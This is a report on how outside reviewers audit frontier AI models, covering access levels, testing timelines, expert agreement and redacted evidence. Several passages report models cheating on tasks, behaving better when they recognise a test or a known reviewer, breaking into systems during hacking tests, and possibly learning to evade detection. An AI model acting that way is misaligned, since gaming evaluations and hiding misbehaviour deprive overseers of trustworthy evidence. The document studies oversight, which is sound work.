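Most of these checks require the developer's code, weights or training records, and outside reviewers rarely get all three. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a typical arrangement, in which assessors by default get selected information and a model that is ready, or nearly ready, for public release. OpenAI grants deeper access when it thinks a test needs it, for example to the model's unedited reasoning or to a version that answers any request, even a harmful one. Many researchers think reviewers can't reach a strong conclusion about safety from inputs and outputs alone, however many tests they run.

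### The argument against relying on black-box tests

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) points out that a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts, more than the number of particles in the known universe. Reviewers therefore have to guess which prompts matter, and they will probably miss a fault that only an unusual prompt triggers, such as a backdoor.

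A black-box reviewer also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a model doesn't explain how to make a nerve agent, it may lack the knowledge, it may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. A clever prompt might get past a refusal or a filter, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 in 2026 because the system refused some of their test prompts and sent others to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Asking a model to explain itself doesn't help much, because language models' explanations often don't match how they reached an answer.

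With white-box access, a reviewer can look for the information a model would need to misbehave. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may tailor its answers to the user's politics. A black-box reviewer can only compare the answers it gives to self-described liberals and conservatives. A white-box reviewer can also train a small program to predict the user's politics from the model's internal states. If the program fails, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics, and that failure is better evidence against tailoring than a few hundred similar answers. If the program succeeds, the model has the information but may not use it.

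Casper and colleagues also want reviewers to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning the code, training data, documentation, deployment details and results of internal tests. For example, developers may spend weeks or months finding the right settings for further training a model, and a reviewer without those settings might train it badly and wrongly conclude that it lacks an ability.

While lobbying the European Union over the AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

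### Evidence from 65 models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how much black-box tests miss. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight Meta model with 8 billion weights, and applied eight methods meant to remove biological knowledge that could help someone cause harm. They kept eight versions from each method and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models.

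The original model scored 70 per cent on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge, where guessing would score about 25 per cent. The researchers tried to bring the knowledge back with five tests that change only the model's input and six that change its internal states or weights.

The method with the best overall results cut the score to 26 per cent. The best input-only test raised it only to 28 per cent, so a black-box reviewer would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best test that changed the model itself raised the score to 66 per cent. For another method, the figures were 24, 38 and 71 per cent, so changing the model completely reversed the forgetting. Only one method kept the score below 40 per cent in every test, and it left its models less able to write fluently.

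Two of the six tests train the model further on biology papers. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of these two recovered at least as much as the best input-only test. Team members from Britain's AI Security Institute then tried an input-only test that their colleagues had not seen. Further training matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. White-box tests can therefore give a cautious estimate of what somebody might achieve with a prompt that no reviewer has thought of, though the five exceptions show it is not an upper limit.

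All 65 models came from one small model, and larger ones may behave differently. The score of 66 per cent measures a real risk if anyone can download the weights, because anyone can then repeat the training. If the developer offers only a chat service, the score is only a warning, since no prompt in the study recovered nearly as much. Further training may teach a model new facts instead of uncovering old ones. A reviewer can check for this by giving the same training to a similar model that never learned the material.

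### A scale for access

If black-box access is too little, developers and reviewers need a way to specify how much more to provide. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* separates three aspects: access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines them into three levels, each of which includes everything in the level before:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
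|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Inputs and outputs, written reasoning, versions from different stages of training, a version that never refuses, filters on or off | Training on the reviewer's own data, token probabilities, the filters' responses | All internal states and gradients, and the filters themselves |
| Information | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, tools, main findings of internal tests, how well the safeguards perform | Settings for tools and sampling, detailed test methods | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
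| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Very large jumps, when the decision to release depends on the result |

Access to token probabilities, which starts at Level 2, can reduce the number of queries a reviewer needs. Suppose a model begins its answer to a certain prompt with a forbidden word once in 100,000 tries. A black-box reviewer would have to send the prompt about 300,000 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the word, while a reviewer with access to the probabilities could read the word's probability from a single run.

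*Expanding External Access* recommends choosing a level for each aspect of access separately, since a company may offer more of some aspects than others. More of one aspect can partly make up for less of another. For example, access to token probabilities can save a reviewer time. But backdoors are hard to find by black-box testing however much information a reviewer has about the model, and three days is too short to do much with full white-box access.

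The paper concludes that the leading developers could offer Level 2 now with little security risk. Companies have already provided parts of it, such as training on custom data. When the paper appeared in January 2026, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access to a closed model. That may change, since the interpretability company Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators.

The labels for levels of access are not yet standard. *Expanding External Access* counts training on a reviewer's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. A contract should therefore list the methods the reviewer may use.

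### How many days testers get

Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days (about four weeks) is appropriate for most evaluations. Testers have usually had much less. Most of the figures below come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that Claude Opus 4.6 researched and a person partly checked. It covers only cases with a published length of access. The last row comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1.

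| Model and release | Tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access 4 weeks before release, 3 weeks of work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AI Security Institute | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
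| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Only GPT-5 came close to the European figure. Testers with less than about three weeks mostly have to rely on tests they already have, because they lack the time to design new ones or rerun those that failed. Apollo Research received Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its release and declined to give a formal assessment, because the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

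METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. Its own testing consisted of three tasks and benchmarks. METR said it had not set out to verify whether the model crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

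*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to give the AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had previously given the institute versions from several stages of development and non-public details of its safeguards. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. Later in September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

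Besides causing delay, longer testing may produce results for a version that nobody will use, because a developer may change a model considerably in its last four weeks of development. Developers could reduce this problem by giving reviewers an early version for the slow work, then a few days with the final version to repeat the most important tests.

### When the architecture is new

A reviewer with plenty of access and time may still lack tools that work on the model. Most tools for inspecting language models assume a transformer that writes out its reasoning as text, picking a token at the end of each step and using it as input for the next. Some newer designs do part of their reasoning in internal states instead, feeding a list of thousands of numbers directly into the next step without picking a token. HRM, the puzzle-solving model that ARC Prize examined, reasons this way.

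A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. An internal state of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, could carry up to 65,536 bits, or nearly 4,000 times as much. Ordinary transformers also have internal states like this, but they apply a fixed number of layers to each token, so a long chain of reasoning generally has to go through the text, where a reviewer can read at least some of it.

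Reviewers rely heavily on a model's written reasoning. METR (2026) had access to the unedited reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and saw the model reason about the test environment. METR also found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. The model could complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, but that figure rose above 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. A reviewer who can't read a model's reasoning would find it harder to spot the cheating, and might not know which figure to believe.

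Level 1 access is therefore less useful for a model that reasons internally. A developer could hand over all the written reasoning, as Level 1 requires, and the reviewer might still see very little of how the model reasoned.

The tools for inspecting internal states need changes too. A reviewer might train a small program to recognise signs of deception in the states of a transformer's 20th layer. A newer model may run the same layer dozens of times, and the same pattern of numbers may mean different things on the third and thirtieth passes. The reviewer would have to retrain the program, using examples in which the model is known to have been deceptive. Such examples are harder to find without readable reasoning.

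Steps that produce no token have no token probabilities. Gradients, which show how a small change in one number would affect the output, work on most networks. But they take more memory with each pass, and ordinary gradients can't be computed through a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to stop.

To adapt the tools, a reviewer would need to know at least:

1. Which computations each layer performs, preferably from the code that runs the model.
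2. What the model carries from one step to the next, and whether any of it lasts from one conversation to another.
3. How many passes the model makes, what decides when it stops, and whether anyone can raise the limit. Extra passes raised HRM's score considerably, so a test at eight passes may say little about what a model can do at eighty.
4. Whether any text that looks like reasoning is part of the computation or a summary written afterwards.
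5. How the developer trained the internal reasoning, and what it rewarded.
6. Which parts of the network run for a given input, if the model uses only some of them at a time.
7. Where the filters and monitors connect, and what they can see.

The reviewer should then test the adapted tools on a copy of the model with a known fault planted in it. If the tools miss that fault, their finding no faults in the real model is only weak evidence that it has none.

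Developers guard their architectures closely. Even the size of a model's internal states can be a trade secret, and *Expanding External Access* warns that evaluators might work it out from token probabilities. The paper's lists of information to share include the design of the filters and of the software around the model, but not the model's own architecture. A reviewer with Level 3 access could infer a good deal about it by watching the model run, but a short document would save time. Developers who share their architecture will often insist on redacting it from the published review.

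### The case for less access

Black-box tests largely avoid this problem. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every informative audit needs at least black-box access, and notes that these tests don't depend on how a system works inside. A reviewer can put the same questions to a transformer and to a completely new design and compare the answers. The results also show how the system would behave in practice, if the reviewer tests the version customers get.

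Deeper access takes up developers' time because staff have to set up secure accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, often in the busy weeks before a release. Some tests also need equipment that few outsiders have. When OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate the worst that criminals could do with them, it asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead of repeating the work. The reviewers recommended changes, and OpenAI adopted some. This was a sensible use of the reviewers' time, but they still had to trust that OpenAI had run the experiments as it described.

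Leaks are a more serious worry, and they can happen without anyone copying the weights. If a layer multiplies a list of 4,096 numbers by a secret grid of weights, anyone who sees the inputs and outputs for 4,096 suitably different lists can solve for every weight. A reviewer could also unintentionally carry ideas from one developer to another, or use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack.

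Casper and colleagues propose several protections. Reviewers could try out their programs on a mock version of the model, then send them to run on the developer's computers and receive only the results. For fuller access, they could work in a secure room at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Secure hardware could also keep the weights hidden during a test. A reviewer would still remember any clever design they saw, but so do the developer's own staff, whom competitors regularly try to recruit.

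With these protections, the risk of leaks justifies controlling deeper access, but not refusing it for models that could do great harm. The case for less access is much stronger when a simple test would answer the question.

### Which claims each kind of access can support

A reviewer should therefore start with the developer's claim and ask for the access needed to check it:

| Claim | Least access that could support it | What could still go wrong |
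|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain task | Black-box | The model may have cheated |
| The service refuses 99 per cent of ordinary harmful requests | Black-box, to the version customers use | The sample may not resemble real requests |
| The safeguards resist skilled attackers | Level 2, with time to design new tests | Someone may find a method that no reviewer tried |
| The model lacks dangerous knowledge, and isn't just refusing | Level 2, with the filters off and further training | The training may not bring out everything the model knows |
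| The model isn't hiding its abilities or aims | Level 3, with training records and the architecture | Nobody has a fully reliable test |
| The developer left virology papers out of the training data | The data and the records of how the developer filtered it | The records may be incomplete |
| A theorem holds for the architecture | The full design and the formal proof | The running program may differ from the design |
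| The gate is on in every copy of the model | Deployment records, system logs and interviews | The company may be hiding a copy |

A developer that makes a modest claim about an ordinary product may need to offer nothing more than black-box access.

Claims about hidden aims are the hardest to support. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had merely learned to avoid detection. METR considers that possibility "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because checking it requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

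Casper and colleagues recommend that every audit disclose what access the auditors had and which methods they used. METR's statement on Mythos 5.1 does much of this. It gives the number of days, the three tests and the main sources of information, although METR also used one source it could not disclose. Readers can tell from it that METR's conclusion depends mostly on what Anthropic reported.

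## Whether the expertise and the methods exist

More access would have let METR check more of what Anthropic told it about Mythos 5.1, but a reviewer with full access can still reach the wrong verdict. Anthropic has complete access to its own models and audits them before release. After Claude broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests, Anthropic wrote that these audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It also searched Claude Mythos 5's training for the cause of the biased reasoning the model showed in one incident, and found no single root cause.

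Outside reviewers mostly have the same methods as developers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls tests for misalignment "still nascent". Testing for misalignment is much harder than testing for capabilities, because it has to establish what a model will do when it gets a chance to misbehave, not just what it can do.

### Who could do the work

In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. He also thinks auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none.

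To audit the developer whose gate blocks nerve-agent instructions, a team would need a chemist to judge whether the listed passages cover the dangerous knowledge, someone who can read the proof, and an engineer who knows how the software picks tokens. Without the engineer, the team might approve the proof and miss the case where the gate blocks nothing because it subtracts the same number from every score.

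Chiodo's rule makes sense for an audit of a whole company, but a reviewer who checks a single claim needs only the skills relevant to that claim. Outside teams are still small for the work they take on. Jurkovic and two colleagues wrote METR's October review of Anthropic's case on misalignment, and Anthropic's new terms provide for six METR staff inside the company. AISI describes itself as the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research, but its size will help little if developers stop submitting their new models, as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly might.

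Developers recruit the same specialists as outside verifiers, can usually pay them more, and have far more computing power. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* points out that some headline results depend on large computing budgets, Anthropic's own test software, or settings that the public service does not offer. Even an outsider with the right skills could not repeat those tests.

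### How often experts agree

When no test gives a clear answer, a review depends on expert judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how far experienced AI safety researchers agree about which research proposals are better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each research question. Four researchers scored each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair.

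The researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time before the discussions, and 68 per cent of the time afterwards on preferences they held with strong confidence. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread a proposal. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences in which the two scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77 per cent.

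A simple model gives a rough estimate of reviewers' accuracy from these agreement rates. If two reviewers work independently and each picks the better proposal with probability *p*, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 77 per cent implies that each is right about 87 per cent of the time, and 53 per cent implies about 62 per cent. A majority vote of three such reviewers would be right 95 per cent of the time in the first case but only 68 per cent in the second. Real panels would probably do worse, because people from the same field make some of the same mistakes.

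The 77 per cent also applies only to the clearest cases, so a single expert's verdict on an ordinary hard question is weak evidence. A developer that can choose its reviewer may be able to find one who agrees with it. Experts might agree more often when reviewing a safety case than when comparing proposals, because they have results to examine and may have weeks to do it. But they might agree less often if Ajeya Cotra is right that many companies' claims are too unclear to check.

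AI models did worse than the researchers. The best, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so even this score is hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models at general agent tasks. Fable 5 reached 69 per cent on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it.

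Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. For now, nobody should rely on a model's opinion of whether a safety argument is convincing, including Claude's opinion of Anthropic's own risk report.

### What a clean test record proves

Enough tests can replace some of this judgement. If a model fails each of *n* independent trials with probability *p*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*⁻ᵖⁿ when *p* is small. This falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3. A reviewer who sees no failures can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 3,000 trials, the limit is 0.1 per cent. A single failure would raise it to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.16 per cent.

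The trials also have to resemble real use, and many sets of tests are less varied than they look. If 3,000 trials consist of 30 questions asked 100 times each, and whether the model fails depends only on the question, the reviewer has in effect only 30 trials. If the model fails none of them, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 10 per cent.

The wording of a test question can affect the result more than the choice of model. AISI measured how often 17 text models admit to being an AI when a user asks, and found rates from 8 to 92 per cent. The phrasing of the question explained 26 to 37 per cent of the variation in the answers, while the choice of model explained only 10 to 18 per cent. A test with a few artificial phrasings would have given misleading results for all 17 models.

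### When a model recognises the test

The 3/*n* rule fails if the model behaves better in tests than in use. Suppose it recognises 96 per cent of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 4 per cent reveal anything about its behaviour in use, so 3,000 clean trials are worth 120. The limit rises from 0.1 to 2.5 per cent. This table adds an invented price of $10 a trial, which may be low for an agent that works for hours:

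| Trials without a failure | Limit if the model behaves the same in tests and in use | Limit if it recognises 96 per cent of tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 22% | $3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2.5% | $30,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 0.025% | $3 million |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 0.0025% | $30 million |

A model that recognises every test could pass any number of them without lowering the limit at all.

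The figure of 96 per cent comes from a real test, where it has a slightly different meaning. On 2 December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) described the findings of the institute's pre-release tests. In 96 per cent of runs in one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider the possibility and reject it, or accept it and behave no differently. It might also consider whether real work is a test.

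Reviewers therefore need to know how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour. The best direct evidence is a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). Peralice gave models a task that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut, and added a line at the start of the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's changed little (57 against 53 per cent). A reviewer who tested Fable 5.2 only with tests this obvious would have underestimated its cheating by a factor of about five. The result comes from a single task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

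Anthropic looks for the same effect inside its models. During an audit, an investigator uses interpretability tools to read the model's internal states, and a judge scores how much awareness of being tested shaped the model's actions. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10, the level at which the readings link that awareness to a particular choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32 and 36 per cent. But cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, an outsider can't tell how much to discount the audit.

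Apollo Research had a similar difficulty in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model seldom deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but according to Fortune (2025), Apollo could not rule out that this was partly because the model recognised that it was being tested.

Realistic tests can help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had models act as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, where they had chances to sabotage safety research. Four models, including Sonnet 4.5, could distinguish the simulations from real use only about as well as chance, but all four are older than Mythos 5.2. The institute's researchers also interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report on how AI may become harder to audit. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in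 AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Chiodo's answer is to sample what a model does when it doesn't detect that it's being observed. This would avoid the problem of models recognizing tests, and a popular service produces plenty of conversations to sample. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that random samples don't let reviewers anticipate problems before they happen. And before a model is released, its developer could sample only its own staff's use. Reviewers probably need samples to catch common faults and realistic tests to look for rare or new ones.

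### When a model recognises the reviewer

A model's behaviour may depend on who the user is as well as on the situation. Programming agents often receive the user's email address automatically. In August 2026 Zhong, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and colleagues published an experiment that gave Claude 280 user identities, in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Claude then did four kinds of task unrelated to the user. It predicted its own behaviour in moral dilemmas, estimated its chances of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to borderline harmful requests.

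The average differences were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had said, and it gave grades 0.11 points lower on a 10-point scale. Some individuals had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude's confidence fell by 5 percentage points, and it was 7.3 percentage points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious.

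Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison for Askell on 24 models from six families. Twenty-two expressed less confidence in their own behaviour when they thought they were talking to her, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. Other people had larger effects on some models, so the results for Askell may understate how much models adapt.

These effects did no obvious harm in the tasks Zhong and colleagues tried. But many alignment tests use invented names and companies, and would not detect anything that a model does only with real ones. If an embedded evaluator logs in under their own name, the model might recognise them as an expert on AI safety and behave more carefully than it would with a customer. Reviewers could run the same tests under several identities and compare the results.

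Reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to notice when it changes its behaviour depending on who the user is. In tests, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned who the user was in 30 per cent of its reasoning, and the Chinese model GLM-4.6 did so in 64 per cent. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3 per cent but still changed their behaviour. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63 per cent.

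A common precaution is to use transcripts in which the model doesn't say that it is being evaluated. Anthropic chose its main examples this way in research on automated audits, but accepted that this was far from enough. The results of Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model's silence is now very weak evidence that it hasn't noticed the evaluation. Steinhardt told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

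### Specialist testers

Of the proposed remedies, testing by specialists has the best evidence behind it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is a recent example. SecureBio got access to several versions of OpenAI's model on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. With the external filters off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, although earlier models had refused them under the same conditions. OpenAI supplied a corrected version, which refused every request in the test. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

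The full product's filters had blocked these requests throughout, so customers were probably never exposed. But the model's own refusals are the backup if the filters fail, and a small team that knew exactly what to look for found the gap in less than a week.

General assurance firms could acquire such skills by hiring specialists. The Illinois law already allows an auditor to contract for technical expertise, so an accounting firm could check records and approvals while a company like SecureBio tests the model. This division of labour seems sensible, and it would meet part of Chiodo's demand without requiring any one firm to employ every kind of expert. The first Illinois audits begin in 2028, so there are no results yet. The firm that signs the report would also need someone who can tell whether the specialists' tests support its conclusion.

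### Shared standards and tools

No agreed standard defines a rigorous audit, as Krywko points out. A fixed list of required tests would soon be out of date, but a standard for reporting tests could last longer, because it would apply to new tests as well. The weaknesses above suggest that a report should include at least:

- the number of trials, how many different prompts they used, and any trials the testers left out
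- every failure, with an upper limit on the failure rate even if there were none
- how often the model recognised the test, and how its behaviour differed when it did
- the identity the model was given for the user
- the exact version and settings tested, and what the tests cost to run.

This would let readers see that a result from 3,000 trials is based on 30 questions. It would not improve the tests, and a developer could fill in every line even if its model had recognised the test.

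Researchers already use shared testing software. Britain's AISI gives away a toolkit called Inspect, and Zhong and colleagues built their experiment on tools made for it. AISI released more of its research software in June 2026, a month after agreeing to work with its Australian counterpart on good testing practice. Common tools save small teams from writing their own and make results easier to repeat. If everyone uses the same tests, however, developers may train their models to pass them, and models may learn to recognise them.

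### Training and AI assistance

Training programmes could ease the shortage of people, but there is less evidence for them. Hasan Baig, one of the three researchers behind *TASTE*, did the work through a fellowship that Anthropic runs. Useful research by a fellow is a good sign, but it doesn't show that such programmes produce people who can audit a company. Training auditors through a fellowship funded by the developer they will audit could also compromise their independence. The *TASTE* results suggest a cheaper improvement. Reviewers could score a safety case separately, discuss their disagreements, and score it again, which at least catches misreadings.

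AI assistance works well when people can check the result. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini search the reasoning from 14,066 trials for signs that the model had recognised a test or a user. It flagged possible recognition of a test in 213 trials and of a user in 118, few enough for a person to read them all. A reviewer could estimate how many it missed by reading a random sample of the rest.

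Automatic graders can also detect what a hurried human misses. When peralice looked over the runs that graders had flagged as cheating by Fable 5.2, the model's account of its work seemed so honest that the graders appeared to have bugs. A closer reading showed that the numbers the model reported differed slightly from those in its code, and that the difference mattered.

The evidence is much weaker for letting AI decide whether a whole safety argument holds. Models tend to accept flawed research proposals, and when told to be severe, they also reject many good ones. For now, a reviewer can sensibly use AI to search transcripts, repeat calculations and look for counterexamples, but should leave the verdict to a panel of people who record where they disagree.

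## Whether readers can rely on a review whose evidence is withheld

The public may see little of the evidence behind an expert panel's verdict, even a careful one, because developers seldom let outsiders publish everything they have read. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it withholds some safety information because it could help malicious people, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Anthropic therefore shows this information to evaluators and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public.

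### What developers want to protect

Information that would help an attacker, such as a cipher that gets requests past a filter, mostly needs to stay secret only until the developer fixes the fault. Information that would help rivals, such as a model's architecture, training methods and figures for computing power, can stay valuable for longer. A reviewer may have to read the full design of a new architecture to check a claim about it, but competitors could copy the design if the review published it. Keeping this information secret protects profits. It may also protect the public if, as Anthropic's chief executive argued in September, the industry is improving its models too fast. Readers usually can't tell which purpose a particular redaction served.

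Developers also hold customers' conversations, which they have usually promised to keep private, and legal advice, which can lose its protection in court if they share it. Reviewers can often report on this material without quoting it, for example by writing that a filter failed in three of the 200 conversations they read.

Reviewers might leak secrets, so METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers working on an evaluation see that model's answers. New staff practise responding to awkward questions. These precautions give developers a reason to share more with METR, but they limit what its staff can tell the public. As a matter of policy, METR tells staff to base any comment about a developer on public information, and to avoid sweeping statements about what developers'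 models can do except in official communications. An employee who knows that a company's public claim is misleading may therefore have to wait for METR to correct it in an official report.

When evidence is withheld, reviewers can at least warn readers about the gaps. METR, for example, has the right to state whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

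### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published its most thorough investigation of a developer's claims so far. It examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do the research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

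METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 on well-specified tasks, which are those that a program or a language model can grade. It would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to messier work.

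The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was only 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would make its recent progress look too fast, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

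METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if progress has gone from 1 to 2 units a year, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra unit, and without AI the rate would be 1.2. METR is confident, however, that growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration.

Readers cannot see most of the reasons for these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers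 at both organisations were unsure what it showed. Chan and Huamani also mention disagreements within METR's team. An expert reader might therefore not reach METR's conclusion even with the redacted evidence.

Anthropic had redacted nothing from METR's October review, which relied on the internal version of a single report. More access gave METR better evidence, but Anthropic withheld much more of it from publication.

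### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Readers of a public report can miss uncertainty that the private version includes, as one comparison in the assessment shows. Anthropic's public report in August described its research as significantly faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

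A difference of 0.03 is not meaningful when the estimates are this uncertain. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anyone outside Anthropic would have had to read both versions to notice this.

The number 2 matters because Anthropic has made it a threshold. According to the summary of the company's scaling policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic will count its progress as "dramatically accelerated" when overall capabilities are improving, or about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI doing research, not to more computing power or other inputs.

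METR published a companion review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August report on the same day. METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That week, Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Readers need evidence on both conditions to judge whether she is right, and much of that evidence is missing from the public version.

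### How much a reader can check

The redactions do not affect every finding equally. Cotra describes what is missing behind METR's estimates of speed and cause, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out a gap in the discussion of bottlenecks:

| METR's finding | What readers get | What Anthropic redacted |
|---|---|---|
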